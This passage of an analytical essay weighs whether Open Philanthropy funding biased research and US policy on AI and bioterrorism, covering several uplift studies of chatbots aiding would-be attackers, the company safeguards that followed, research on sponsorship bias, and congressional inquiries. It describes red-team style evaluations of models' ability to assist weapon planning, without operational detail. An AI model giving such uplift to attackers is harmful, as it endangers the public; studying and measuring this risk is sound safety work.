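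Another SecureBio employee, who disclosed being funded by Open Philanthropy, argued that biosecurity researchers often hold evidence that would be dangerous to publish. This is generally true of the field, and it makes outside criticism harder. But that danger does not explain the missing comparison group, because publishing how well people scored using Google would have revealed nothing hazardous. 1a3orn replied that anyone who wants laws passed on the basis of secret evidence has to be unusually careful with the evidence they do show, and should pay critics to work with them.

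The most relevant reply to the proxy charge was that Open Philanthropy had also paid for research that supported the opposite view. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argued that one late stage of any programme to make a catastrophic biological weapon is vastly harder than the others. In his view, only a well-resourced organisation could get through it, and AI would not help much because real-world data is lacking at that stage. He therefore thought governments should put less effort into restricting access to biotechnology, including by screening DNA orders, and more into intelligence gathering.

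Open Philanthropy was supporting both sides of the argument. Montague, who thanked Esvelt for "numerous stimulating and cordial disagreements", acknowledged grants from the foundation. He worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, where Connell had complained of pressure to please the same donor.

1a3orn's essay does mention a paper by a Future of Humanity Institute researcher with a very similar argument, probably this one, and complains that the movement's forums had ignored it. It does not mention that Open Philanthropy had funded the researcher. That omission weakens the darker explanation, because a foundation that wanted only papers that supported its policies would be unlikely to pay for one calling some of its favoured safeguards pointless. The complaint about attention is still fair, though. Policy papers repeatedly cited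 the classroom exercise, and funding a sceptic is not enough to get people in Washington to read the sceptic's work.

The quarrel spread to the Effective Altruism Forum, where one commenter in *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* said the essay implied that Open Philanthropy was either supervising its grants badly or paying for propaganda, and in either case did not deserve the movement's support. The commenter agreed that the research was poor and was unsure about the rest, but thought it wrong to ignore the accusation. A researcher at another funded organisation replied to the original essay that in a year and a half the foundation had hardly ever asked for work on a specific subject. This is one person's experience, but it matches Bordelon's own remark that the foundation often attached few conditions to its money.

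### RAND's null result

RAND had meanwhile been running the kind of experiment the critics wanted. Mouton, Lucas and Guest reported the results in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* in January 2024. Fifteen teams of three researchers played attackers in one of four fictional scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, and eleven also had one of two chatbots. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could work on it for up to 80 hours.

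Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological and for operational feasibility. Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product, so that strength in one could not make up for failure in the other. A plan with a 9 for biology and a 1 for operations would get a 3, compared with a 5 under an ordinary average.

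The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the plans of teams with and without a chatbot. They also judged that the worrying answers chatbots gave mostly repeated what was already on the internet. Raji had told Politico something similar a few weeks earlier. They cited Bordelon's December article when listing who had raised concerns about the subject. They presented the work partly as a response to a letter from House Science Committee leaders, who had complained about the quality of AI safety research and called for better metrics.

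The result is weaker than the headline suggests. The study had only four internet-only teams, so a moderate benefit from the chatbots could easily have gone unnoticed. Mouton and colleagues thought that differences in the members' skills and approach probably mattered much more than access to a chatbot. A forum post about the study, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*, also pointed out that every plan scored between "untenable" and "problematic". With scores that low, it is hard to see whether a chatbot made some plans slightly less bad. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought RAND had probably overstated its conclusion, because the experiment tested planning but the announcement was about the risk of an attack.

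Before the results were out, 1a3orn objected that the design unfairly favoured teams with a chatbot, because RAND barred the teams from using printed books while the chatbots had presumably learned from textbooks. The objection is sensible, but this bias would have made chatbots look more useful than they were, so it cannot explain why RAND found no benefit.

It is less certain who paid for the research. Open Philanthropy's May 2023 gift to RAND for biosecurity is the most likely source, but nothing ties it to this experiment. It is safe to say only that RAND did the research and had a great deal of Open Philanthropy's money.

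1a3orn had also thought that RAND's funding, and its president Jason Matheny's seat on Anthropic's trust, should count somewhat against the study. Then the result went against the funder's fears. It was also awkward for RAND, because Jeff Alstott had told the Senate in September that existing models could already assist attackers. If donors or managers at RAND were suppressing unwelcome findings, this was an obvious one to suppress. The experiment was under way before Politico's series began, so the result cannot have been a hasty response to bad publicity, although the publicity might have affected how RAND worded it.

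A single null result is good evidence against the claim that the money bought conclusions, but it is much weaker evidence on whether the money decided which subject RAND studied. A donor worried about engineered pandemics would have been glad to see the question studied, whatever the answer. The forum poster had earlier passed on alarming claims through the effective altruism newsletter, and said that this made it important to publicise the negative result.

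Walsh reviewed RAND's experiment alongside a similar one that OpenAI published the same month. OpenAI gave 100 participants, half biologists with doctorates and half students, either internet access alone or internet access and GPT-4. With GPT-4, the biologists scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a 10-point scale and the students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI paid for its own experiment and would have benefited from a reassuring result.

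By the end of that year the sceptics seemed to be ahead. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research, concluded that the available scientific evidence did not support the popular concerns. It recommended studying the whole chain from idea to attack, much as 1a3orn had. Several of its authors worked at Cohere, an AI company that publishes the weights of some of its models, so the sceptics' side also had interests at stake.

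### What changed in 2025 and 2026

All of these experiments used models that are now far out of date. In April 2025, Götting, Medeiros and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions about solving practical problems in virology labs. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities, while OpenAI's o3, then the company's best model, scored 43.8%. Open Philanthropy had funded both organizations behind the test, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. But this time the researchers had a human comparison group, and a model could have failed the test.

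It was still an exam, so a high score shows that a model can answer hard questions about laboratory work, not that a beginner with the model could do the work. Getting from one to the other is a research problem in itself. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a GovAI report, is about how to convert such test results into estimates of risk.

The companies added safeguards before the question was settled. In May 2025, nearly two years into the two-to-three-year period covered by its warning, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against biological and other weapons. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them, but it could no longer rule this out. In its own trial of a planning task, people with the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for people with only the internet. The groups were small, with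 a margin of about 13 points either way. In July, OpenAI took the same precaution with ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive proof that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, so a critic could count the company's decision as more evidence from the same circle. Commercial motives are hard to judge, because warnings can make a product seem powerful, but safeguards cost money and annoy paying customers, including biologists with innocent questions. OpenAI's decision is somewhat better evidence than Anthropic's, because OpenAI had published a mostly reassuring result a year and a half earlier.

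Two studies from February 2026 came closest to settling the matter, and they seem to disagree. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with chatbots were an estimated 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a plausible range from 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four tests with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet.

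The other was a randomised trial in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site recruited 153 novices, gave about half of them chatbots, and set everyone practical tasks meant to stand in for work a weapon-maker might need to do. Of those with chatbots, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five) of those with only the internet. The chatbot group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but no single difference was statistically significant. Pooling the data, the researchers estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so chatbots could have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances.

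The two results are compatible if novices lack more than knowledge. On 1a3orn's first condition, Raji's objection no longer holds in general, because by 2025 chatbots gave beginners far more than they could find by searching. The second condition is still in doubt, because the advantage mostly disappeared in hands-on work. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), a science policy group, reported that experts saw such practical skill, which is hard to write down, as one reason uplift is so difficult to measure.

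The two studies reveal little about the much stronger models of late 2026. They also tested people typing questions into a chatbot, whereas Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects biologists to hand their questions to AI agents that run specialised design software for them, as he told Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. According to the same article, the danger depends on whom the tools help most. A tool that helps complete beginners could reach far more potential attackers than one that helps only trained scientists.

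### Is there a pattern by funder?

| Study | Who paid for it or ran it | Compared with | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | Two authors at SecureBio, which Open Philanthropy funded | Nothing | Alarming |
| Gopal and colleagues, 2023 | Open Philanthropy | The same model with safeguards | Alarming about future models; none of 17 people fully succeeded |
| Montague, 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Nothing (a theoretical argument) | AI adds little |
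| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | RAND, which Open Philanthropy funded | Internet only | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI | Internet only | Gains of 0.88 and 0.25 points out of 10, not significant |
| *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, 2024 | Several authors at Cohere | Nothing (a review) | Evidence does not support the concerns |
| Virology Capabilities Test, 2025 | SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, both of which Open Philanthropy funded | Expert virologists | Model 43.8%, experts 22.1% |
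| Anthropic's planning trial, 2025 | Anthropic | Internet only | 63% with the model, 25% without |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026 | Scale AI and SecureBio | Internet only | About four times as accurate |
| Active Site's laboratory trial, 2026 | Active Site | Internet only | 5.2% with chatbots, 6.6% without |

The ten studies are too few to show a pattern by funder. Six have a link to Open Philanthropy, and four of those six reported alarming findings, compared with one of the other four. If funding had nothing to do with the findings, chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided about 26% of the time. That figure depends heavily on how the studies are classified. It would rise to 50% if Active Site turned out to have Open Philanthropy funding, and fall to about 8% if Anthropic were counted as linked to the foundation because of Moskovitz's investment.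 The studies also differ in method and share some authors, so even this rough calculation makes them look like stronger evidence than they are.

The type of task and the date of the study explain the results at least as well as the funding does. The experiments from 2023 and early 2024 that included an internet-only group found that chatbots helped little. The 2025 models helped a great deal with written and computer-based tasks, but much less with hands-on laboratory work.

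The pattern is clearer by research group. SecureBio staff took part in all four alarming studies linked to Open Philanthropy, while the two funded studies that reached the opposite conclusion came from RAND and Montague. Esvelt had warned in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, that thousands of people could one day release new pandemics, so his concern predated the 2023 grant. The foundation's most likely influence was to choose a group that already held this view and help it publish more. As a result, two weak experiments entered policy debates in 2023 before anyone had published a controlled one. SecureBio's later studies were much better and still produced alarming results.

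A list of published studies cannot show what research went unfunded. The charge would be much stronger if Open Philanthropy had turned down sound proposals from sceptics while funding a classroom exercise. The foundation's records of rejected AI biorisk proposals would show whether it did.

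## Does a funder's ideology disqualify an expert from being called neutral?

Most of Open Philanthropy's critics did not claim that the foundation told researchers what to find. They thought that officials were listening to a movement and believed they were listening to neutral experts. Written out as an argument, the proxy charge goes roughly like this:

1. Open Philanthropy had its own view of which risks from AI and biology matter most, and it wanted policy to reflect that view.
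2. It paid the advisers, or the organisations that employed them.
3. The advisers promoted its view, either because of the money or because they already believed in the cause.
4. Officials took the advisers for neutral experts.
5. Officials who knew about the money and the beliefs would have had good reason to trust the advice less.

Conclusion: the advisers acted for the effective altruism movement, and officials gave their advice more trust than it deserved.

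Nobody disputes that Open Philanthropy had a view and funded advisers, but it is less clear that all the advisers shared that view. Mike Levine, the foundation's spokesperson, told Bordelon that it funded "many who don't particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks". Montague's sceptical paper supports his claim, as does the Senate testimony of CSET's Dewey Murdick, who played down the danger from chatbots. The charge that advisers are not neutral can therefore be true only of particular people, and whether it is true of them depends heavily on what "neutral" means.

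### Four meanings of "neutral"

People in this dispute used "neutral" and "independent" to mean at least four things: having no stake in the outcome, being free of the funder's control, holding no prior view, and disclosing one's ties. An adviser can easily meet some of these standards but not others.

Imagine a virologist who spent ten years studying influenza. In 2016 she concluded that an engineered pandemic could kill billions of people, and she began giving a tenth of her salary to charities that effective altruists recommend. In 2021 she joined a think tank funded mostly by a foundation that shares her concern about engineered pandemics. Her contract let her publish whatever she concluded. In 2023 she told a Senate committee that the government should restrict AI models that could help someone make a virus. Her written statement named the think tank but not the foundation.

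She owns no shares in an AI company and earns nothing extra if the senators follow her advice. But her job depends on the foundation renewing its grant, so she has a small stake in keeping it happy. The foundation cannot change her testimony, which is the kind of independence that RAND and CSET claimed for their own staff. Such guarantees protect only against instructions from a funder, however. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) points out that even small favours make people want to return them, including people of good character.

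She plainly held her view five years before the foundation paid her. As for disclosure, anyone who looked up the think tank's donors would find the foundation, but a busy senator would probably not look.

An AI company's lobbyist would do worse than the virologist on stake and control, but better on disclosure because everyone in the room knows who pays a lobbyist. Senators are used to discounting what lobbyists tell them. The virologist deserves more trust, but senators are less sure how much to discount what she says.

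Having no prior view is a poor standard for any expert. A scientist who had studied epidemics for twenty years and had no opinion about which ones to fear would be a strange choice of adviser. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) reports that philosophers of science largely consider value-free science unrealistic and worry more about "preference bias", in which a result unduly reflects what the researcher wanted to find. The critics would also fail a test that required having no prior view. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, as a co-author of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, clearly had a view on whether present harms should come first.

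### Would the rules have profited the funder?

The financial version of the charge is that the advisers promoted rules that would benefit OpenAI and Anthropic financially, and that their funder had ties to both companies. Levine denied any interest in profit. Dustin Moskovitz, who had promised to give away any return on his Anthropic shares, told Bordelon that his goal in investing came "from the exact same place as our non-profit work".

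The promise is a good answer to an accusation of greed. But it also means that Moskovitz would have more to give away if Anthropic's shares rose, so the cause had a financial interest in the company. An official weighing advice about AI licences might reasonably want to know that, even if nobody involved would get richer.

Venkatasubramanian agreed with Deborah Raji that licensing would favour the leading companies, whereas Levine expected it to burden them most. Much of the cost of a licence would not depend on a company's size, because any applicant would need lawyers, safety tests and secure computers. If these cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.2% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in sales and 20% at one with $100 million. Venkatasubramanian said the message to lawmakers was to be terrified, followed by "only I can help you".

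Legal scholars have described similar behaviour in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which says companies often promote standards that mirror their own practices, knowing that poorer rivals will struggle to comply. A former congressional staffer said much the same to Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), who interviewed AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*.

Wei and colleagues count a policy as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry brought it about by influencing policymakers. Open Philanthropy's critics could not show that licensing met either condition, because Congress had not passed a licensing law. They were predicting capture, which is legitimate but needs different evidence.

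In most of the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues conducted in early 2024, experts worried about the opposite outcome, that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition. One of them, an economist at a think tank, said that barriers created by rules were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars, because the cost of computing would already keep most newcomers out. The interviews give Levine some support, although RAND, a party to the dispute, had a connection to the study. Its human subjects committee had approved the protocol, and RAND posted the paper on its website.

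Research from outside that circle supports the same conclusion. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of corporate capture in 100 articles published around four AI policy events between 2023 and 2025. They found 249 cases, most commonly the narrative that regulation is unnecessary or bad for innovation. Companies that wanted fewer rules would have had little use for advisers who wanted licences. OpenAI did publicly ask for licences, but Wei and colleagues noted that many companies that support regulation in public support it much less in private.

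The Technoskeptic's *Once You See the Big Tech Bias*, a reply to a later Politico article, complained that Bordelon alleged capture without evidence. It contrasted the roughly $1 million a year that AI safety groups spent on lobbying with the $957 million spent by companies interested in AI. The comparison is lopsided because the $957 million covers lobbying on every issue, by companies that included OpenAI and Anthropic. The comparison also leaves out grants to think tanks, which were Open Philanthropy's main way of influencing policy.

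Sincere advisers can still end up helping a company. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after the Baptists who wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds and the bootleggers who profited from the ban. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that these alliances need not be cynical. Raji could be right about who would gain from licensing, and Levine could be right about why the advisers supported it. The financial charge is weak where it infers the advisers' motives from who gains. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) note in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* that a rule that matches what one group wanted is not by itself proof of capture.

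### Can a donor influence people who already agree?

The ideological version of the charge is that the foundation paid the advisers because they already believed in the cause, and it does not depend on a corrupt motive. Defenders can reply that a donor cannot have influenced people who already held their views. This is true of individuals such as Jason Matheny, whom nobody had to persuade.

A donor can change what officials hear without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 100 researchers study a question, 20 of them are alarmed, and each publishes one paper a year. A donor then gives the alarmed researchers enough money to publish three papers each. Alarming papers rise from 20% of the total to 43%, although nobody has written anything dishonest. An official who reads ten papers at random would then find about four alarming ones instead of two.

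Philosophers call this process "industrial selection". In *Experimentation by industrial selection* (2017), Holman and Bruner used the history of medicine and a formal model to argue that industry money can bias a whole research community "without corrupting any particular individual". This requires only that researchers use different methods and that the field rewards success. Companies fund the people whose methods tend to produce welcome results, those people publish more, and the field promotes them. Holman and Bruner also warned that independent funding can make the problem worse unless it comes with further restrictions, presumably because merit-based grants go to researchers industry has already helped. Their warning complicates Filippa Lentzos's preference for public money in biosecurity.

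The effect grows if someone then selectively publicises the favourable results. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) describes how the two strategies reinforce each other, because selection increases the supply of favourable studies to publicise. Something similar may have happened with the MIT classroom exercise, which policy papers cited far more than its design justified. This would not have required a plan, because campaigners naturally cite studies that support them.

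A funder that chooses advisers who already agree with it influences their audience, but not the advisers themselves. Whether this does harm depends partly on whether the funder is right. A foundation that had paid for extra work on coronaviruses in 2015 because it feared a pandemic would have skewed the field in a useful direction. The industrial cases usually involve a company that wants one answer whatever the truth is, and Open Philanthropy had no comparable reason to want AI to be dangerous. It did have a prior belief about the danger, which can make a funder just as slow to notice contrary evidence, but it also paid for some of that evidence.

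Funding can also draw attention away from a subject. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor et al., 2025) gives the example of Coca-Cola paying for research on exercise and obesity, which may be sound but distracts from sugar. Venkatasubramanian feared that talk of catastrophic risk would have a similar effect, because he thought Congress would legislate on AI once and then lose interest. "If you only have one shot, what do you do?" he asked. But Open Philanthropy, unlike Coca-Cola, gains nothing obvious when people stop talking about the neglected subject, in this case biased software. Some AI companies might gain, but that is again an objection about financial interests.

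Some scholars would call this capture even without a company behind it. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) cites a definition that covers "intellectual, ideological, or political forms of dominance". Wei and colleagues also describe "cultural capture", in which policymakers adopt the views of people they admire, know socially or see as members of their own group. This fairly describes how well-connected experts might win people over, but it also describes how good arguments spread. The broad definition therefore makes it easy to accuse anyone persuasive of capture.

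### What research on sponsorship has found

The best evidence that funders affect findings comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing drug and device studies by sponsor. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results on whether the product worked (plausible range 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 in every 100 other studies had favourable results, about 64 in every 100 manufacturer-sponsored studies would. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (plausible range 1.19 to 1.51).

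The company-sponsored studies did not look worse than the others on the usual checks for bias, and they were more likely to keep patients and doctors properly unaware of who was getting which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. An expert reviewer who found nothing wrong with the methods could therefore still miss the bias.

The gap between results and conclusions is wider in systematic reviews, which combine earlier studies. Cochrane's *Financial conflicts of interests and results, conclusions, and quality of systematic reviews* found that reviews with financial conflicts of interest were 1.98 times as likely to favour the treatment in their conclusions. Their statistical results showed no clear difference, though only two small studies had compared them. The bias may therefore arise when reviewers interpret the results. Similarly, the most alarming sentences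 in the papers on the 2023 chatbot experiments went well beyond what the experiments had measured.

These figures do not carry over to Open Philanthropy, because the medical studies usually compare industry funding with a group that includes non-profit funding. *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* (Jørgensen, Maric and colleagues, 2008) reported a median quality score of 2.5 out of 7 for industry-supported work and 6 for work with non-profit or no support. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reported that none of 54 industry-sponsored evaluations reached a neutral or unfavourable conclusion, compared with 13 of 35 others. Those 35 included evaluations with non-profit funding, as well as some that had no funding or disclosed none.

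These results don't yet support a defense of Open Philanthropy, because none of the studies measured funders like it. A charity that pays for research on heart disease usually does not care which company's pill wins. Open Philanthropy did have a view about AI and pandemics, so it falls somewhere between that charity and a drug company.

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) is closer in subject. It examined 295 articles in leading journals. About 49% had authors with recent ties to technology companies that the journals' rules would have required them to disclose, but only 20% of the articles disclosed any. Articles with ties got about twice as much attention from other researchers, policymakers and the press. Ties were also unusually common in work on users who share misinformation and rare in work on how platforms operate. The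 study could not establish why, and technology companies, unlike Open Philanthropy, also control data that researchers need.

The evidence on think tanks comes mostly from interviews. In *No such thing as a free donation?*, Egeland and Pelopidas studied the funding of nuclear policy analysts by arms contractors and by governments that rely on nuclear weapons. According to Responsible Statecraft, they concluded that the most generous funders have considerable influence on debate by affecting which questions people ask. That agrees with what Lentzos said about biosecurity, though the nuclear analysts' funders had a direct interest in the weapons.

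None of this research separates money from belief. Borjas and Breznau (2026) tried to measure the effect of belief alone in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*. They used an experiment in which 71 teams of researchers, who had stated their views on immigration beforehand, used the same data to estimate whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. After adjusting for such things as the teams' academic disciplines, Borjas and Breznau found that pro-immigration teams' estimates were 0.085 higher than anti-immigration teams'. That is roughly the distance from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of the adjusted estimates. Most of the difference came from how the teams set up their analyses.

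This experiment is no longer good evidence for the ideological version of the charge. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) found a coding error that had in effect excluded 80 estimates from four teams, all contrary to the hypothesis. With the error corrected, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Belief may still bias research, and it would be surprising if it never did.

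### Did officials know who was advising them?

The premise that officials mistook the advisers for neutral experts has the least direct evidence. Venkatasubramanian said of the network that "it's all kind of hidden", but Bordelon's October article quotes no official who felt misled.

Washington think tanks are often secretive about their funding. The Good Lobby's *Who funds think tanks and why* summarises a study of 50 leading American think tanks by the Quincy Institute, itself a foreign policy think tank. Nine were fully transparent about their donors, 23 were partly transparent and 18 revealed nothing. By March 2026 the study covered 75 foreign policy think tanks, and about 40% disclosed no donors, according to the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026). On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?*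 (2025) reports a wider survey in which 35% of North American think tanks disclosed their funding, compared with 67% in Asia and 58% in Africa. A co-author of the Quincy study wrote that article, so the two sources are not entirely independent.

By these standards Open Philanthropy was fairly open, since it published most of its grants and its reasons for them. But publishing a grant online is different from telling the person receiving the advice. The Quincy tracker would not have helped a Senate aide much either, because it tracks money from governments and Pentagon contractors, not foundations.

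According to the Quincy figures, RAND received about $1.4 billion from the US government over roughly five years, or some $280 million a year. The $26 million it got from Open Philanthropy in 2023 was less than a tenth of that annual amount. Open Philanthropy presumably funded a much larger share of RAND's work on AI and biosecurity, but RAND as a whole could have survived losing the foundation's money, whereas CSET could not easily have.

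In January 2024 VentureBeat asked several people outside the effective altruism movement about its influence. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, most directly rejected the idea that officials were being duped. He said the department had worked on AI safety long before "self-promoted 'effective altruists' stumbled into Washington policymaking circles". Beall knew the department well, but he also ran Gladstone AI, which sold AI training and testing to government and industry, so he had a commercial reason to defend officials' judgment.

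Dan deBeaubien, who led AI research at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, knew of effective altruism but seemed to think it was more of an ethical AI organisation. He was not advising Congress, but if someone in his position had missed the movement's focus on catastrophe, some congressional staff probably had too.

Two of the critics worked for competitors of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, said that large language models were not an existential threat and that a worldview that morally justifies amassing personal wealth deserves suspicion. Yoav Shoham, a co-founder of AI21 Labs, saw both "thoughtful attention to responsible use" and "less grounded fear-mongering" in the movement. He doubted that stolen model weights were the main thing bad actors needed. Both companies might have faced new costs if the movement's proposals had become law.

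Marek Posard, a military sociologist, thought that neither effective altruism nor effective accelerationism, an opposing movement for faster AI development, was "particularly helpful" for policy. Because he worked at RAND, he was hardly an outsider to the dispute. He defended RAND's diversity of thought and invited anyone to try pushing an ideological agenda there, but his public criticism of both movements is better evidence of that diversity than his assurance.

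Ian Bremmer, president of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, was harder to place on either side. He said it would be wrong to assume that the push to protect model weights was purely a cynical business calculation. But he objected that people who seriously expect the world might end see all other dangers as trivial. This criticism is better than most of those about money because it would apply even to an adviser with no donor.

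### Does it matter where a claim comes from?

The advisers' defenders replied that a claim's origin does not settle whether it is true. If a chatbot can help someone make a virus, it can do so no matter who paid for the experiment. Rejecting a claim because of its source is a fallacy, and some journalists came close to committing it, especially when they dwelt on the advisers' private lives.

The reply is that officials often cannot check the claim, so they have to judge the source. In an invented example, an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI model would seriously help attackers. An open-minded expert would warn about the model 80% of the time if it were dangerous and 10% of the time if it were safe. For a committed adviser, those figures would be 95% and 60%. By Bayes' rule, a warning from the expert should raise the official's estimate to 47%, while the same warning from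 the adviser should raise it only to 15%.

So the source can be a good reason to give a warning less weight, but never a reason to conclude that it is false. The same calculation gives the committed adviser's reassurance more weight. If that adviser says the model is safe, the official's estimate should fall to about 1.4%, compared with 2.4% if the open-minded expert says so. Critics who distrusted RAND because of its donor should therefore have given its null result on chatbots more credit.

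The source matters less when an adviser shows the evidence, because others can check it. Tran and colleagues studied 2,664 public comments on possible federal AI rules. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as those from businesses. But commenters also cited their own work. About 55% of these self-citations came from 38 of the 779 commenters, and 13 of those 38 were civil society organisations.

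Tran and colleagues also use the political scientist Roger Pielke's distinction between issue advocates and honest brokers, which fits the dispute better than "neutral" does. An issue advocate supports a particular policy and offers evidence that narrows the choice, while an honest broker sets out a wider range of options, including ones the expert may not favour. Either can have strong beliefs and a generous donor. Jeff Alstott was an issue advocate when he sent his licensing plan to congressional staff, which was not improper as long as they understood that he was acting as one. A senator who wants to know which kind of adviser he has could ask for the best argument against the proposal and the name of someone who believes it.

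## How did politicians use the reporting?

Members of Congress first took up the subject in December 2023, while Politico's series was still running, in a letter about the quality of AI safety research. Within a year, a senator was describing Open Philanthropy as an arm of the AI companies. By September 2026, the Pentagon was publicly contrasting effective altruism with "Americanism".

### The House letter to NIST

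The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In late 2023 it was setting up an AI Safety Institute, which would write guidance and pay outside researchers to study AI risks. On 14 December six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director about how the agency would spend the research money. Frank Lucas, the committee's Republican chairman, and Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, led the group.

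The Science Committee leaders wanted NIST to award grants transparently, hold recipients to the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers, and brief the committee on its plans. They wrote that findings in AI safety research were "often self-referential" and lacked the quality that comes from answering expert criticism. The main passages are in *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), a press release from the office of Valerie Foushee, one of the signatories. The pseudonymous critic 1a3orn had reached a similar conclusion a month earlier, after following citations about AI and bioweapons back to a classroom exercise.

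In their letter, the six lawmakers did not name the organisations that NIST meant to fund. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) covered the letter without mentioning RAND or effective altruism. Politico's article of 26 December, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, was mainly about RAND.

Heather Vaughan, Lucas's spokesperson, gave Politico the most definite account. She said NIST staff told the committee on 2 November that they intended to fund two outside groups, with no apparent competition or public notice, and then failed to mention the plan at a public session on 17 November or at a briefing on 11 December. Vaughan would not say whether RAND was one of the two groups. Two anonymous sources, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a major technology company, told Politico that it was.

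The same two people said that RAND's ties to Open Philanthropy worried the committee. No member said so on the record, and the specialist's employer was presumably a company that NIST's future tests might affect. But the letter's one direct link to RAND is a footnote in which the six listed a recent RAND report on AI and biosecurity as a worrying example of research without academic peer review. RAND did not publish the final results of its chatbot experiment until January, so they must have meant an earlier report, perhaps an interim one on the same experiment.

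It is still unclear whether RAND got the money. NIST told Politico that it was exploring a competitive process and that "no determinations have been made". It also promised to answer the committee "through the appropriate channels", according to a WIRED article that AIPressRoom republished. Congress then cut NIST's research budget by $33 million for 2024. In written answers to the same committee, NIST (2024) said that $12.3 million of the cut would come from grants and similar awards, mostly ones it had not yet made. A new award to RAND would have been easy to drop, but NIST did not list the awards it gave up.

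Lucas, Lofgren and Foushee all sent NIST written questions after that year's hearing. Lucas asked why the institute needed $50 million, but none of them asked about RAND or grants for AI safety research. They may have received a satisfactory answer in private or lost interest. MeriTalk reported that Jay Obernolte, a Republican signatory, later planned a bill to make the institute permanent under its new name. He evidently did not object to the government studying AI risks, as long as it did so properly.

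### Cruz's letters to four agencies

On 1 July 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the Commerce Department, the Transportation Department and the National Science Foundation. Axios broke the news in *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff*. Cruz asked how agencies had completed more than 100 tasks under Biden's AI order after hiring only 150 people for AI work. He suspected that they had borrowed staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, with outside groups paying the salaries.

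In his letter to NSF, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he asked for a list of everyone working there under the IPA and similar programmes, with their titles, duties and copies of their agreements. He also asked how many staff NSF had hired or reassigned for AI work since October 2023, and what share of their time they spent on it. He set a deadline of 15 July.

Cruz cited Bordelon's first article for the concern that fellows were shaping policy to benefit their funders. He also cited two 2022 Politico articles about Eric Schmidt and one from January 2024 about the campaign against Biden's order. He relied on the New York Post for the claim that Dustin Moskovitz was paying "his fellows" at the National Security Council and the Defense and Commerce departments.

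From these examples Cruz concluded that "large AI technology companies" were influencing the administration from the inside. But his examples were two rich men who had left Google and Facebook, respectively, and neither man's philanthropy was a technology company. The press release headline, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, presented as fact what he had mostly raised as a question in the letters.

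Cruz could have used a better example, Bordelon's December 2023 report on fellows whose backers did include Google and Microsoft. The NSF letter doesn't cite that article, perhaps because those fellows worked in Congress. Instead, a footnote names two officials who had previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A former employer can influence an official, but it is no longer paying their salary.

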